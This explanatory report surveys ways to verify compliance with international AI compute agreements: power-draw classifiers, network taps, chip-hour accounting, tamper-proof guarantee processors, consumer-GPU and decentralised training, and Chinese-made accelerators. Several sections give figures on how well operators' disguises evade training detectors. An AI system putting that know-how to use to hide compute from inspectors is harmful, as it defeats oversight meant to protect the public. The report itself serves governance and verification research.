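Recorders deeper inside the data centre would reveal more than a gateway at its edge, because they could copy what the chips send one another during training. Taps would be most informative on the direct links between chips, but they are also hardest to fit there. Nvidia's links are proprietary and carry terabytes per second, and a tap built for them would not fit the links that Google and Amazon use. Connections between servers are slower, at around 100 gigabytes per second, and follow more open standards. Even at that speed, a recorder would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only samples. According to Baker and colleagues, nobody has yet worked out how to confirm from such recordings that a cluster ran only the declared program.

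Inspectors could also restrict traffic without recording it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a slow connection to everything else. The slow connection can carry the text users send and receive, but not the much larger volume of data a big training run must exchange. This requires only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to the operator's code.

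For a new chip, inspectors would have to recalculate the size of the group. Measured by TPP, 128 Cerebras wafers equal at least 1,600 H100s, which is close to the 2,048 H800s DeepSeek used to train V3. A group of that size could train a substantial model without any outside connection.

### Telling training from other work

Power meters need no access to the operator's data. Training tends to draw power in a regular rhythm, because the chips calculate together, exchange results and start again. Software can learn to recognise such patterns.

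One early classifier described by Ansari identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. Its developers used the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains records from a university computing cluster. The classifier's inputs were the cluster's power use, its network traffic, and how heavily each machine used its accelerator's cores and memory.

A classifier that is 95% accurate can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 jobs are forbidden training runs and the classifier is wrong about 5% of each kind of job. It would flag nine or ten of the forbidden jobs and about 50 of the permitted ones, so roughly five alarms in six would be false. University cluster users also have no reason to disguise their work. In April 2026 Ansari found that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against operators trying to disguise theirs.

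Several researchers ran such tests later in the year. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) covers both customers who hide training from a cloud company and owners who hide it from a regulator. It uses readings reported by the chips themselves, which an owner may be able to alter. Its classifier reached 98% accuracy across nine types of GPU, but detection fell to 43% against one method of disguising training, according to Kimpson's summary in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026).

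*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo, 2026) describes measuring the power draw of an Nvidia H200 from outside. The 930 five-second recordings covered 17 language models and 25 other programs. A classifier was 97% accurate on models that were not in its training data, and a strengthened version detected at least 99% of training workloads under three of four disguises. Kimpson reports that detection under the fourth was between 48% and 88%, and that an additional test raised it to at least 98%.

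A single meter for a whole data centre may also be useful. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the repeating pattern that training produces, using simulated power data. With two readings per second and a false-alarm rate of 1%, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs. Only one of eight disguises defeated it, hiding training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of these disguised runs. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93–267% more computing power to produce an equally good model. If those results hold in real data centres, an operator could hide training from the meter for a while, but only by using much more computing power.

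### Comparing a chip with its own past readings

Classifiers may transfer poorly to new hardware. Kimpson applied two of Gargiulo's published classifiers to recordings from another H200. One completely missed a disguised training run. The other detected it but also classified all the permitted reading of users' prompts as training. The two recording set-ups differed, which may explain part of the failure. But if a classifier can fail when moved from one H200 to another, inspectors can't assume that it will work on a TPU.

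Kimpson tested a method that does not need to transfer. Inspectors record the current a chip draws during each permitted task, then raise an alarm if later readings differ from this reference. On one H200, it caught all 188 scored periods of training hidden among declared work, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which might be innocent.

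The method depends on a good reference recording. If the recording leaves out a permitted task, the alarm sounds almost constantly during that task, so inspectors will notice the mistake. But if the operator runs training during the recording, the method can miss later training without inspectors noticing. Inspectors therefore have to supervise the recording and regularly test the alarm with known training. They also have to record several sessions, because the method wrongly flagged 29% of the same work on other days when its reference came from a single session.

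To cover a new chip, inspectors would need several days of supervised recording and a probe that fits the chip's power supply, but no help from the chipmaker. The method is therefore promising for unusual accelerators, although the evidence comes from one GPU running a small, 168-million-parameter model. The operator in the experiment also didn't adapt its disguises to the alarm. Checking a cloud company that runs many models would require many more reference recordings, and Kimpson did not test how the effort grows with the number of models.

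### Accounting for every chip-hour

Recognising training is not enough when a rule permits some training runs and forbids others. Baker and colleagues would therefore compare the work that an operator declares with the work its chips could have done in the same time:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a program achieves. Suppose 1,000 H100s run for 1,000 hours, or a million chip-hours, and reruns support a declaration of 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations. An H100 can do about 3.56 × 10¹⁸ operations per hour at peak speed.

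At 40% utilisation: 1.4 × 10²⁴ ÷ (3.56 × 10¹⁸ × 0.4) ≈ 980,000 chip-hours
At 50% utilisation: 1.4 × 10²⁴ ÷ (3.56 × 10¹⁸ × 0.5) ≈ 790,000 chip-hours

The declared work explains nearly all of the chips' time if the program achieved 40% utilisation, but leaves more than 200,000 chip-hours unaccounted for if it achieved 50%. Utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, so inspectors need a good estimate. For Nvidia's chips, they can look at what other developers have achieved. For a new accelerator, only the maker and its first customers may know what is achievable, and the maker could misstate even the peak speed. Inspectors could compare the chip with familiar ones, or take samples apart and scan their circuits.

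Baker and colleagues accept that outside measurements are imprecise, and consider them most suitable where a small share of undeclared work would not matter much. A small share becomes more likely to matter as developers learn to get more from the same computing power.

### A secured processor beside the accelerator

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each accelerator and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with another chip, called a guarantee processor. This processor sits between the accelerator and the outside world and has access to all data and instructions that pass in or out. It could compare them with the declared workload and send inspectors a signed result without revealing the data. It could also enforce rules, such as limits on which other chips the accelerator may connect to.

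The design would give inspectors much more detail than a power meter, but it depends more on the type of chip. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the guarantee processor needs robust access to measurements from the accelerator, enough speed to run its checks, and a reliable clock. Accelerators differ in their connections, shape and cooling, so engineers would have to adapt the interface and enclosure to each one. An enclosure around a whole server would need less adaptation, but its processor would have less access to what each chip does.

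Rival states would also have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs could each supply a guarantee processor, and that the device could lock itself if the two processors disagreed. In their example, the second processor might raise the overhead from 5% to 10%. They also suggest placing observers in the factories and testing a random sample of finished devices. Testing one device in 1,000 would give a 63% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised devices.

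In November 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version of such a device in less than two years, and then fit it to existing chips. But in April 2026 Ansari still described the approach as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. He also found no published answer to how much the extra processor would slow the accelerator. Open-source designs for security processors, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, could supply part of the device. As of late 2026, there appears to be no published account of a complete one.

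### What a new chip requires, and how long it takes

The table sets out what someone would have to redo when a new accelerator comes into use.

| Method | Work needed for a new accelerator | Is the maker's help needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway at the edge of the data centre | Almost none | No |
| Reruns | A trusted machine with the same chips, or converted code | Useful |
| Limits on network traffic | New group size and speed limit | No |
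| Taps between chips | A new tap for each maker's links | Usually |
| Power classifier | New examples of training and other work | No |
| Power reference | Supervised recordings of every permitted task | No |
| Chip-hour accounts | New estimates of peak speed and utilisation | Useful |
| Guarantee processor | New interface and enclosure | Usually |

The methods that need no help from the chipmaker are the quickest to extend to new chips. Suitable power probes already exist, and the work for each new chip is mainly recording its power use. Installing probes everywhere would take longer, because precise measurements may require one sensor per accelerator, which would mean millions of sensors. One sensor per server rack would be much cheaper but less accurate.

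Changes to the circuit board are the next quickest. A maker might add a small monitoring processor within months if it did not have to change the accelerator or its memory. New features in the accelerator's own silicon take longest. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for the features to spread, or five and a half to eight years in total. By then, a start-up may have replaced its first accelerator several times.

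Equipment that fits around existing chips also avoids the cost of replacing them. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### Cost, secrecy and inspectors' access

Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the records for later checks would add around 0.01% to the cost of running a large model on the same data. Most of the expense of verification would come from rerun facilities, sensors and staff. Inspectors would need a rerun machine and reference recordings for every kind of accelerator, however few of them were in use, so rare designs would cost the most per chip to verify.

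The risk of exposing secrets is a more serious objection. A rerun requires the operator's model and code, and sometimes its customers' private prompts. Taps and sensors might also contain hidden spying equipment. Baker and colleagues propose limiting these risks by storing data only briefly, exempting customers with little data, and using simple, published device designs that both sides can take apart. But a tap inside the data centre is useful only if the data are unencrypted or the operator shares the key, and either could make the data easier to steal.

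Every method also depends on access to the building. Inspectors must install equipment, supervise recordings, and look for unmetered power cables and other routes data could leave by. In nuclear arms control, the host's staff accompany inspectors at all times, and data centres could adopt the same practice. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that greater access can often make up for missing technology. Relying on access would allow checks to start sooner, but governments would have to open their most sensitive sites to a rival.

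Harack, Trager and colleagues are more optimistic in the University of Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*. They conclude that states could verify many agreements on AI without speculative advances in technology, even if militaries and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work. However, the agreements they consider verifiable today are mostly ones in which states pool resources, or share chips and knowledge of AI's risks. They judge that rules on what data centres compute can't be verified today, but could be after five years of serious effort, including installing special hardware and building a data centre that both sides could verify. Their conclusion is a good reason to start developing the equipment, but it doesn't show that an agreement signed next year could rely on it.

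A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would take a cruder interim approach and require operators to switch off any chips for which the available checks could not give enough assurance against forbidden use. Inspectors don't need a reference recording or a rerun machine to confirm that an accelerator has no power, so this rule could cover a new design from its first day. However, the operator would also be unable to use the chip for legitimate work.

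## Consumer graphics cards and small clusters

Power meters, gateways and reruns are useful only if inspectors know which building to enter, and consumer graphics cards sit in millions of homes and offices. Companies sell these cards for games and video editing, but the fastest can also train and run AI models. The cards cost far less than data-centre accelerators. If they did the same work for less money, a regime that covered only accelerators would push buyers towards them.

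### One card against one accelerator

The table compares the H100 with the RTX 5090, the top gaming card that Nvidia released in January 2025. The technical figures come from Nvidia's specifications. The H100's price is the one Rahman (2026) uses in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*. The RTX 5090's price is its launch price, and buyers have often paid more.

| | H100 | RTX 5090 |
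|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit speed with 32-bit totals (trillion operations per second) | 989 | 210 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 32 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 3,350 | 1,792 |
| Fastest link to other chips in the server (gigabytes per second) | 900 | 128 |
| Maximum power (watts) | 700 | 575 |
| Price | $25,000 | $2,000 |

By arithmetic speed alone, 1,000 H100s equal:

1,000 × 989 ÷ 210 ≈ 4,700 cards

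The 4,700 cards would cost about $9.4 million, compared with $25 million for the H100s, before servers and networking. They would draw 2.7 megawatts, nearly four times as much as the H100s. About 2,400 cards would be enough with 16-bit totals, but those are usually too imprecise for training.

IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, written before the RTX 5090 went on sale, found that high-end consumer cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre GPUs and offer three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar. The figures in the table give a similar advantage of 2.7 times with 32-bit totals and 5.3 times with 16-bit totals.

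Memory reduces the advantage, though not because the cards have too little of it in total. Together, 4,700 cards have 150 terabytes, almost twice as much as 1,000 H100s. But it comes in small pieces. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the chip stores each parameter along with its latest correction and some running averages. For a model with 72 billion parameters:

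72 billion × 16 bytes ≈ 1,150 gigabytes

That fills 15 H100s or 36 cards, before counting any intermediate results. Chips that share a model have to exchange data constantly, and the cards' links are a seventh as fast as the H100s'. Each exchange also involves more cards, so they spend more of their time waiting.

IAPS projected that data-centre GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as consumer cards in 2025, and about five times as fast by 2035. By the 2025 estimate, 3,000 consumer cards could replace 1,000 data-centre GPUs. The forecast is based on published research and interviews, not measurements of a working cluster, and it assumes a substantial engineering effort. Nvidia's driver licence prohibits data-centre use of many of its consumer cards, and the company has reason to keep them poor at large AI jobs so that businesses buy its more expensive chips.

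IAPS estimated that a well-funded Chinese effort could acquire hundreds of thousands or even millions of consumer graphics cards in ten years, although the United States already restricts exports of the fastest ones, such as the RTX 4090. Better enforcement could cut the number to about a third. A million RTX 5090s would match about 210,000 H100s in arithmetic speed, which is less computing power than the largest single data centres had at the end of 2025. IAPS expected such a stockpile to provide at most a fifth as much computing power as China's own AI chips, so the incentive to build one depends mostly on how good those chips become.

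### Sharing one training run over slow links

Communication is much harder between cards in different buildings. In ordinary training, each chip processes part of a batch of text and calculates small corrections to the model. All the chips then combine their corrections before starting the next batch. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that this happens several times a second.

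A home internet connection is too slow for the repeated exchanges of corrections used in training a large model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek's V3, which has 671 billion parameters. At a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, exchanging one full set of corrections would take about eight days. Training needed roughly 235,000 exchanges, so the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

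In 2023 researchers published a method called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which makes the exchanges much rarer:

1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy alone, on its own share of the text, for up to 500 steps.
3. Each site calculates how much its copy has changed and sends the difference to the others.
4. The sites average the differences, apply the result to the shared model, and begin again from there.

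With 500 steps between exchanges, the sites send a five-hundredth as much data. In Epoch AI's example, that would still leave about ten years of communication, so developers also compress what they send. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe one way to do it. Each site divides the differences into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block. Every number sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position:

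Uncompressed: 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits
Compressed: 64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits
131,072 ÷ 896 ≈ 146 times smaller

The site saves what it left out and adds it to later differences, so most of the information arrives eventually.

Reducing communication makes training less efficient, because the copies drift apart while the sites train alone, and averaging them wastes some of the work. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computing power. If each further eightfold increase reduced efficiency by the same proportion, a run on 10,000 sites would need about six times as many operations as a run in one data centre. Nobody has tested the method on close to that many sites.

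DiLoCo also requires each site to hold the whole model, so a single gaming card cannot take part in a large run. The alternative is to give each site only some of the model's layers and have the sites pass intermediate results along a chain for every batch. With larger models, the sites spend a smaller share of their time communicating, because doubling the width of a layer doubles the data passed between sites but roughly quadruples the arithmetic at each one.

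### The largest runs so far

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two uses of these methods. A large company can spread a training run over several of its own data centres, or many independent contributors can train a model together over the internet. The first use matters less to a regime that already monitors large data centres. The table lists the main published runs of the second kind, with INTELLECT-1, from late 2024, for comparison. The operation count for Consilience assumes the usual six operations per parameter per token.

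| Run | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Chips | Operations | Time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 | 1.0 | Up to 112 H100s | 6 × 10²² | 82% |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 | 1.2 | – | 3 × 10²³ | – |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 | 1.1 | Usually up to 160 B200s | 4.8 × 10²³ | 94.5% |

Lidin and colleagues call Covenant-72B the largest run of its kind. Anyone could join, and at least 70 participants contributed at some point, with about 17 in an average round. Participants trained alone for 20 minutes at a time, then took 70 seconds to exchange and combine their results. Each exchange in INTELLECT-1 took more than eight minutes, although its model was a seventh of the size.

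The 94.5% measures how little time the chips spent waiting, not how much the model learned from each operation. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's similarly sized LLaMA-2-70B, which had trained on almost twice as much text. It did worse on several other tests, and after further training it scored 63.9% on school mathematics problems, against 79% for a comparable model from a conventional data centre. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models learned from different data, so these scores can't isolate the effect of slow links. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) adds that most research on DiLoCo measures how well a model predicts text, and little of it measures performance on practical tasks after further training.

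The Covenant-72B training run provides little evidence about gaming cards because it joined small clusters of very expensive chips, and each cluster could hold the whole model. Each participant was expected to have at least eight B200s, which equal about 18 H100s by TPP.

The closest example of training on consumer graphics cards is a June 2026 run by the company Pluralis. According to Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion article by a supporter of the approach, Pluralis trained an 8-billion-parameter model on thousands of mixed GPUs, some of them in gaming machines. If the run used a trillion tokens, as INTELLECT-1 did, it would have taken about 5 × 10²² operations, a tenth of Covenant-72B's total.

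Large companies are also studying these methods. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a second-hand account of Decoupled DiLoCo, Google's version, which lets sites with different generations of chips work at their own pace. Google used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, and the model did as well on standard tests as one trained the ordinary way. The regions had connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, at least 30 times as fast as a typical home upload.

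None of these runs comes close to the frontier. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet runs used about 1,000 times less computation than the largest conventional ones, such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B falls within the range Epoch AI gave for the earlier runs, and used about a twentieth of the operations in the EU's training threshold. A data centre with 750 H100s, roughly the number that fits under the American limit on rented computing power, could do the same amount of work in under three weeks at 40% of peak speed. For now, developers have easier ways to get a model of this size.

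Internet training has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while the largest conventional runs have grown about fivefold. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years from the end of 2025. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, because the organisers would have to attract an enormous amount of hardware. The biggest volunteer computing project, Folding@home, simulated proteins at a peak of 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that speed, a 100-day training run would total about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, similar to GPT-4's training run. The Bitcoin network, whose equipment is worth about $30 billion, shows that payment can attract much more hardware than goodwill does. Epoch AI estimates from these two examples that today's networks could grow by 30 to 3,000 times but probably won't reach the frontier this decade.

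### Running a model on ordinary cards

Consumer cards are a much better substitute for data center chips when running models than when training them. Cards answering different users' questions don't need to exchange data, so 1,000 separate cards can serve 1,000 users.

As with the H20, memory bandwidth matters most for a single user, and the H100's lead over the card is fairly small there. A model with 30 billion parameters stored in 4 bits each takes up 15 gigabytes, so the upper limits are:

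H100: 3,350 ÷ 15 ≈ 223 tokens per second
RTX 5090: 1,792 ÷ 15 ≈ 119 tokens per second

The card is more than half as fast as the H100 at about a twelfth of the price. The H100's lead grows when it serves many users at once, partly because it has more memory for their conversations.

Even a model too large for one card needs little communication between cards to run. If several cards each hold some of Covenant-72B's layers, each card passes on 8,192 numbers per token, or about 16 kilobytes at 16 bits each. By contrast, one full, uncompressed set of corrections for the same model takes 288 gigabytes.

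Newer training methods blur the distinction between training a model and running it. Developers now improve models by having them attempt many problems and rewarding the successful attempts, and producing those attempts means running the model. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect collected attempts from more than 800 contributing machines, according to Epoch AI, and producing them used four times as much computing power as the training itself. A rule that permits scattered cards to run models but not train them would therefore still let them do most of the computing in a project like this.

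Aarne and Petrie accept that malicious users could run or adapt models on consumer GPUs, but expect that these users would rarely have access to the parameters of powerful models. This expectation depends on developers keeping the parameters secret. Covenant AI published its model's parameters for anyone to download, and most other projects that train models over the internet aim to do the same.

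### How small a site inspectors can find

Koopmanschap and Barten find that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw 10 megawatts, are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them. Detection relies mainly on satellite images, because a site of that size needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. Only an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, so investigators could check each one.

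Detection becomes much harder below that size. A site of 1,000 H100-equivalents uses the same kind of cooling as hospitals and supermarkets, and a site of 100 fits in a shipping container. There are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above a tenth of a megawatt, and in the United States alone millions of ordinary businesses use electricity on a similar scale. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that an actively hidden site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents would escape detection.

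They caution that the 10-megawatt figure rests on a single analysis of satellite images. The classifier in that analysis recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every one below, but the sample contained only four of the smaller sites, too few to establish where detection stops working. A better classifier might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may already be able to.

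Chip records give another estimate of what could be hidden. Epoch AI traced the owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but located the buildings that house only about 3 million (15% of the total). It looked only for large sites, so a more thorough search would find more. Of the 4.5 million chips without traced owners, about 1.1 million have Chinese owners and 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

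Consumer cards are outside both the count and the analysis, but their power consumption makes a large group of them in one place easier to notice. If RTX 5090s needed as much supporting equipment per watt as H100s do, a 10-megawatt site could run about 12,000 of them:

12,000 ÷ 4.7 ≈ 2,600 H100-equivalents

A warehouse of gaming cards would reach the size at which satellite detection works well with about a quarter of the computing power of a similar warehouse of AI chips. Satellites can't detect a card in someone's home, and the risk that such cards pose to the verification regime depends on whether scattered cards can do anything dangerous together.

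### Whether the threshold has to keep falling

Aarne and Petrie argue that nobody is ever likely to train models close to the best of their time on large numbers of home computers. The runs described above support them so far. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* argues the opposite, that "no core technical blocker" stands in the way of training by volunteers, although it accepts that internet links are 100 to 1,000 times slower than those in a data centre. Pluralis sells this technology, so it has an interest in the claim, but Epoch AI also expects that slow links will not be the limiting factor for some time. The disagreement is therefore more about how many chips people will contribute and how much efficiency this kind of training will lose than about whether the method works.

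Small data centres are a more immediate problem than home computers. Rahman concludes from a simulation that a determined developer could exceed the training thresholds in existing laws by combining sites too small for any proposed register, though at a higher cost than in one data centre. His simulation extrapolates far beyond the experiments it is based on, most of which used no more than 16 copies of a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns, without using a simulation, that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres. It therefore favours tracking chips over searching for secret buildings.

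Falling compute needs make both problems worse. As developers find better training methods, they need fewer operations to reach the same level of ability. Suppose the requirement fell threefold each year, and a dangerous capability took a cluster of 10,000 H100s today:

After one year: 3,300 H100s
After two years: 1,100
After four years: 120

The cluster needed would shrink within four years from one that satellites can usually find to one that fits in a container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a threshold meant to prevent that capability would have to fall at the same rate.

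Aarne and Petrie reply that better methods also help developers with the most chips. Those developers stay ahead and can use their stronger models to build defences before others catch up. A regime could then focus on the most capable current models and let older capabilities spread.

If governments want to know who is building the most advanced systems, Aarne and Petrie's argument is persuasive and consumer cards hardly matter. But staying ahead doesn't help if the goal is to stop anyone from ever reaching a fixed level of capability, so Koopmanschap and Barten's concern applies there. In their reply, Aarne and Petrie also assume that defences will arrive in time. That may be reasonable for software attacks, where a stronger model can help fix the flaws first, but it is less certain for biological weapons, where defence involves factories, hospitals and vaccines.

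### Four responses and their cost to owners

The simplest response is to exempt consumer devices. Aarne and Petrie favour this because governments could hardly recall the cards already in use, so restricting new ones would do little to stop a malicious user. They expect inspections and intelligence work to reveal any large-scale use by states or big companies. If officials needed more assurance, they could ask distributors to document that a random sample of cards went to ordinary buyers. IAPS also recommends keeping the distinction between consumer and data-centre chips for now, since chip designers can work around most technical definitions. But it wants BIS to monitor sales and refuse exceptions for buyers on the Entity List. Ordinary owners would not notice these measures, though distributors would have slightly more paperwork.

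Governments could instead ignore single cards but require registration of clusters above a certain size. One draft treaty sets the limit at 16 H100s, or about 75 RTX 5090s by arithmetic speed. Almost no private owner has that many, but some animation studios and university laboratories do, and they would have to register and perhaps accept visits. Several groups below the limit can still work together, which is the same weakness that clusters exposed in the 1990s. A lower limit would reduce that risk but cover many more innocent owners.

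A third option is to limit the links between chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest a small tax on fast networking features in consumer chips, or an incentive to sell more restricted devices like games consoles, which make it hard to run arbitrary software. Most gamers would lose little, but students and small research groups that join a few cards together would pay more or be unable to do so. Limiting links would hinder large clusters in one building, but it would do much less to prevent training with methods designed for slow connections, and almost nothing to prevent people from running models. Limiting home internet speeds would go further, but Rahman rates the burden on society as extreme and recommends against it.

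The last response is to count memory as well as speed. Rahman proposes registering any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if its speed is below the limit. Some older accelerators have a lot of memory for their speed, so a small cluster of them can hold a larger model and be more useful in a shared training run. He estimates that the rule would raise the cost of an illegal 10²⁵-operation run by about half but not prevent it. He considers the burden low because workstations with four to eight GPUs and standard eight-GPU servers with 640 gigabytes fall well below the memory limit.

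Rahman's rule spares gamers and animation studios because it does not count GDDR, the cheaper type of memory their cards use. For the same reason, it does not restrict the use of consumer cards as a substitute for the chips it covers. If a regulator counted GDDR too, 40 RTX 5090s would reach the limit, and many of the studios that Rahman intended to leave alone would have to register. That burden is hard to justify until someone trains a much larger model on gaming cards than the 8-billion-parameter one that Pluralis reportedly trained. A register of large clusters, whatever chips they contain, would cover the more serious risk without affecting people with a card or two at home.

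## Chips made in China and a proposed treaty

A register of large clusters can cover any kind of chip, but only where a government is willing to enforce it. Huawei designs its Ascend accelerators in China, the Chinese foundry SMIC makes them, and Chinese companies buy most of them. American licences and company tracking tools can't cover these chips, so verifying them would require China's consent.

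### How many Ascend chips there are

Huawei's main accelerator of 2026 is the Ascend 950PR. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reported in May that the company aimed to make about 750,000 of them that year and expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. The production target is consistent with the 572,000 accelerators of all models that Huawei reportedly shipped in the first half of the year, but neither figure comes from an independent count.

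Huawei announced in September 2025 that the 950PR would do 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. If that is accurate and Huawei meets its target:

1,000 × 8 = a TPP of 8,000
750,000 × 8,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 380,000 H100-equivalents

A year's production of the 950PR would then equal about 2% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

Older chips add to this. Huawei said in September 2026 that customers had deployed more than 1,000 "super-nodes" of its Ascend 910C, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*. A super-node is a group of chips with links fast enough for them to work as one machine. Huawei's standard version has 384 chips and, by the company's figures, matches about 300 H100s. If all the super-nodes are that size, they add at least 300,000 H100-equivalents.

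Huawei is relying on large clusters to make up for weaker chips. Inc. Russia reports that Huawei's newest links will soon connect up to 100,000 Ascend chips. The next model, the 960DT, should go on sale in early 2027 instead of late 2027, and Huawei promises to roughly double performance with each generation. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, cautions that some of Huawei's figures still need a data sheet to support them.

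Leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, still train their models on Nvidia chips and use Chinese chips mainly to run them, according to Inc. Russia. That may change with Huawei's 950DT, a version of the 950 intended for training. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of these in Inner Mongolia, which would match the computing power of about 80,000 H100s if the 950DT is as fast as the 950PR. Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon also design accelerators, so a complete count of Chinese computing power would have to include their chips as well as Huawei's.

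### Factories and memory

Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand. SMIC produces the 950PR without extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines and gets far fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC does on comparable processes. Tom's Hardware reports that the price of the 950PR had risen by about 20% by May. Huawei later raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, blaming a shortage of components.

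SMIC wants to increase its advanced production fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, and to reach 500,000 a month by 2030. Huawei is adding two dedicated factories whose ownership is unclear. These are ambitions, and low yields could mean far fewer finished chips than that many wafers would normally produce.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the other constraint, since the United States bars the three big makers from selling it to China. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* found that no Chinese company could yet produce HBM in volume. CXMT, the largest Chinese maker of ordinary memory, has reportedly begun early production runs of an HBM3E product it has not fully qualified. CXMT can afford to keep trying because it made a net profit of about $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, after a loss a year earlier.

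Huawei designs its own HBM but does not say who makes it. This secrecy matters more for verification than the shortage does. Inspectors could count accelerators by counting HBM stacks if they knew where the stacks came from, but in China they would not know which factory to visit.

### Whether export controls helped Huawei

Neither a BIS licence nor the Chip Security Act applies when a Chinese company sells its own chips in China, and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence reads data only from Nvidia's GPUs. The United States can still restrict what Huawei and SMIC import, such as HBM and lithography machines. These restrictions affect how many chips the companies can make but don't show where the chips go.

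Export controls have probably increased demand for Chinese-made chips. In late 2024 Nvidia supplied the vast majority of the AI chips that Chinese cloud companies used. By May 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said its share of the Chinese accelerator market was zero, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent were ordering from Huawei. DeepSeek also adapted its V4 model to Huawei's Ascend chips before releasing it in April, and gave early access to Huawei but not to Nvidia or AMD.

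But Huawei launched its first Ascend 910 in 2019, three years before the AI chip controls began, so China would have built accelerators anyway. American refusals to allow sales also can't fully explain Nvidia's absence from China in 2026, since BIS began considering H200 sales case by case in January. The controls on HBM and chipmaking machines help explain why Huawei can't fill its orders. Together, the controls leave China with fewer chips than it would otherwise have, but more of those chips are not subject to any American check.

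### Chinese regulators question Nvidia about backdoors

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip and told it to submit supporting documents. A backdoor is a hidden way to access or control a device. The US government had recently agreed to let Nvidia resume H20 sales. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature. It published no evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia denied that its chips had one. In the following weeks Chinese authorities urged companies to avoid the H20.

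The regulator had a commercial reason to raise doubts about Nvidia, since Huawei stood to gain, but a government can also worry sincerely about a rival's chips. The Chip Security Act was only a bill at the time, but that was enough to make the H20 suspect.

The US government would have the same doubt if Huawei built the check. A signed reply from an Ascend chip can be trusted only if Huawei protected the key properly and did not give a copy to the Chinese government. Each side would therefore want equipment it could take apart, or inspectors on site, before it relied on features inside the other's chips.

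### A draft treaty between the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the most detailed proposal for bringing both countries' chips under one set of rules. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a likely cause of human extinction, published it in November 2025. No government backs it. It is meant to halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, so many of its rules are stricter than a more modest agreement would need.

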